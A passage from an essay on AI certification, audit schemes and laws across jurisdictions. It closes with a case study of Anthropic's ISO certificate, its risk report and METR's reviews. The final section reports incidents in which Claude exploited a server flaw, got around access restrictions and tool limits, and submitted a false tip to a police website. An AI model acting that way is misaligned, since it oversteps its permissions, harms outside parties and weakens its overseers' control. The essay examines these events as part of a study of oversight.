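Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, imposed much broader duties, including reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Its defence was also harder to use. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. However it found the violation, it also had to prove that it otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and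 continued to debate its replacement, so a firm needs to check the text now in force before relying on these provisions.

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework, ISO's AI management standard or another recognised framework. The Act does not give operators a legal defence in return for complying.

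### Britain, Singapore and South Korea

The UK government wants to improve the quality of AI assessors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three approaches: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. The government chose to start with professionals because standards for assurance were still immature. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on what information developers should give them. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

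This order makes sense if accreditation bodies have no settled method to accredit against. But a professional qualification doesn't define what "fair" means for the CV tool either.

Singapore has focused on the AI system and how it is tested. AI Verify, which the government's media and technology authority launched in 2022, combines technical tests with process checks based on 11 principles, such as transparency, robustness and fairness. Developers can run the software in their own environment, so they don't have to hand over their model or data. The resulting report has no pass mark. The CV firm could use AI Verify to produce evidence cheaply in a form that a customer could read, but the customer would have to decide whether the results were good enough and trust that the firm had chosen representative applications.

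The authorities have also published a mapping between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001. It helps a company reuse documents, since a record of who approved a release can serve as evidence for both. A result under one still can't replace a result under the other, because an auditor who saw good test figures for one version would have to find out whether the company tests every release.

South Korea is the only one of the three to include voluntary certification in a general AI law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and for approving loans. Providers have binding duties, such as risk management and human oversight. They must also make an effort to have their systems verified or certified in advance, but they need not succeed. The practical effect comes mainly from public purchasing, because a public body that wants to use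 high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products with such verification or certification.

| | UK roadmap | Singapore's AI Verify | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | At first, the people who assess AI | An AI system and the processes around it | High-impact AI systems |
| Assessor | A future professional scheme would assess the assessors | The developer, or someone it hires | Verification and certification bodies, with government support |
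| Consequence | A qualification that clients can look for | A report to show customers | Priority consideration by public buyers |
| Main gap | An agreed method for the assessors to use | An independent check, unless the developer pays for one | Depends on how good the bodies' schemes are |

Of the three, the Korean design gives a company the strongest reason to get certified, because a government is a very large customer. It is also the riskiest if the certification schemes are weak, because a public body may rely on the certificate instead of doing its own checks.

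### Europe's separate rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act also applies to the language model behind the CV tool, but Article 43 does not, because it covers only high-risk *systems*. The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models does not require a conformity assessment before launch, a notified body or a CE marking.

Under Article 53, the model's developer must keep technical documentation, give companies like the CV firm the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

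Until harmonised standards exist, a developer can follow the EU's code of practice to show that it complies. Signatories that make the most advanced models generally have to involve independent outside evaluators. Exceptions apply, for example, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or if the developer can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status in any of these processes.

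### Graded audits and licensed verifiers

Outside the EU's rules, an audit of an advanced model can range from a week of testing through a public interface to months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and elsewhere, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The highest level requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

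Grades of this kind would show how thorough an audit was, which ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do not. They would also let a government ask for a high grade only where a failure would be catastrophic. But a high grade requires giving auditors access that could leak trade secrets or the model itself, and few people have both the skills and the independence to use that access. Careless readers could also mistake the audit's grade for a rating of the model, even though a company might do badly in the most thorough audit available.

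METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a voluntary pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. An assessor that looks at several companies in the same period can compare them, which no company's own report can do. But a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

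A state could supply the authority that voluntary auditors lack. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. In its original form, the bill would have given developers with a certificate a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. It stalled in committee that year, but the idea of state-licensed verifiers still has supporters. They argue that specialist bodies can update their requirements faster than a legislature can, and that protection from lawsuits would make developers want the certificate.

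The objection is that developers would choose among verifiers competing for their business, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, but here a lenient verifier would offer legal protection as well as a certificate. An injured person might lose in court because of a lenient inspection. The state could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but only after finding out that the verifier was bad. A state that tries this should copy Gujarat's reforms and limit the defence to the risks the verifier examined. The Texas defence is more modest and safer because the company has to show how it found a specific violation.

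### Five documents about Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a certificate, assesses its own risks, lets METR review the assessment, and reports some of what goes wrong. Each document covers something different, so a good finding in one doesn't make up for a bad finding in another.

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, dated January 2025, certifies that its AI management system met the standard within the certificate's scope. Scope matters even more here than for the CV firm because a model developer sells access to finished models, tests unfinished ones, and lets its own staff use both. A certificate that covered research and evaluation would be much more relevant to the incidents described below than one limited to customer products, which would give no information about the test environments. A customer can find out what is covered by asking for the scope statement.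 Even a certificate with the broadest scope wouldn't show that Claude is safe, since the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic risks, including those from *misalignment*, meaning that a model has aims its developer didn't intend. The report divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. The company lists ways in which it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. All of this is first-party evidence, because Anthropic chose the method, made the judgement and is responsible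 for the model that reviewed it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training worked. That reason will not hold for long, because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable.

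The reviewers were much less satisfied with the argument than with its conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk was low, and quoting only the second part would make a critical review look like an endorsement.

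### More access, less to publish

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR reports that it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and that its conclusions stayed the same. The later reviews had different terms. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that METR's researchers would get access to internal systems similar to what employees have.

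In November METR published two reviews based on much more than a report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. For it, METR saw a private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement was about a threshold that Anthropic had written, and had revised since its previous risk report, whereas a notified body applies requirements that the provider can't change.

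METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

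In October METR published all its conclusions, though it had seen only a report. In November it had seen far more material, but readers could check far less of it. Deeper access is still an improvement because someone outside the company has now seen that material, but METR's independence matters more because readers have to take more on trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the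 job under the rules for financial auditors.

The criticism that METR is too close to Anthropic is serious, but METR publicly criticised Anthropic's methods and disagreed with it about the threshold, which a captive auditor would be unlikely to do. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR can publish its disagreement but must leave the decision to Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports a related criticism from Nathan Calvin, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, nobody can say in advance what Anthropic would have to do after a bad review.

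Whether METR counts as a third party depends on control. A company that can veto a review has some control over what the public learns, even if it never uses the veto. A scheme owner could remove the doubt about the reviewer's status by giving it the right to publish its conclusions, allowing redactions only for stated reasons, and letting a second reviewer with the same access check whether those reasons were valid.

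### What the incidents mean for the certificate

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and less serious than that of the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

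| Document | Question it answers | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does the management system meet the standard, within its scope? | An outside certifier |
| Anthropic's risk report | Does the company think the risk of catastrophe is low, and why? | Anthropic |
| October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Does the company's argument about misalignment hold up? | METR, from the internal report |
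| November review by METR | Does the argument about automated research hold up, and had the models crossed the threshold? | METR, with extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's report of unintended actions | What has Claude done that it shouldn't have? | Anthropic |

These incidents don't show that the certifier was wrong to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for faults, but requires the organisation to correct them and deal with the causes. The report's evidence on whether Anthropic did this is mixed. Anthropic investigated, told the agencies and changed its testing, but it was slow in at least one case. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

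If the certificate covers evaluations, the next surveillance audit is the place to examine that delay. Auditors could ask whether the impact assessment considered the owners of websites that Claude might reach during a test, who was reading the logs in July, and whether the new restrictions apply to every team. They might record a nonconformity or find that the management system had worked reasonably well. If the certificate doesn't cover evaluations, the auditors may have no reason to look into the delay, and a customer who relied on the certificate would need to ask Anthropic the same questions. The police department could also complain to the certifier.
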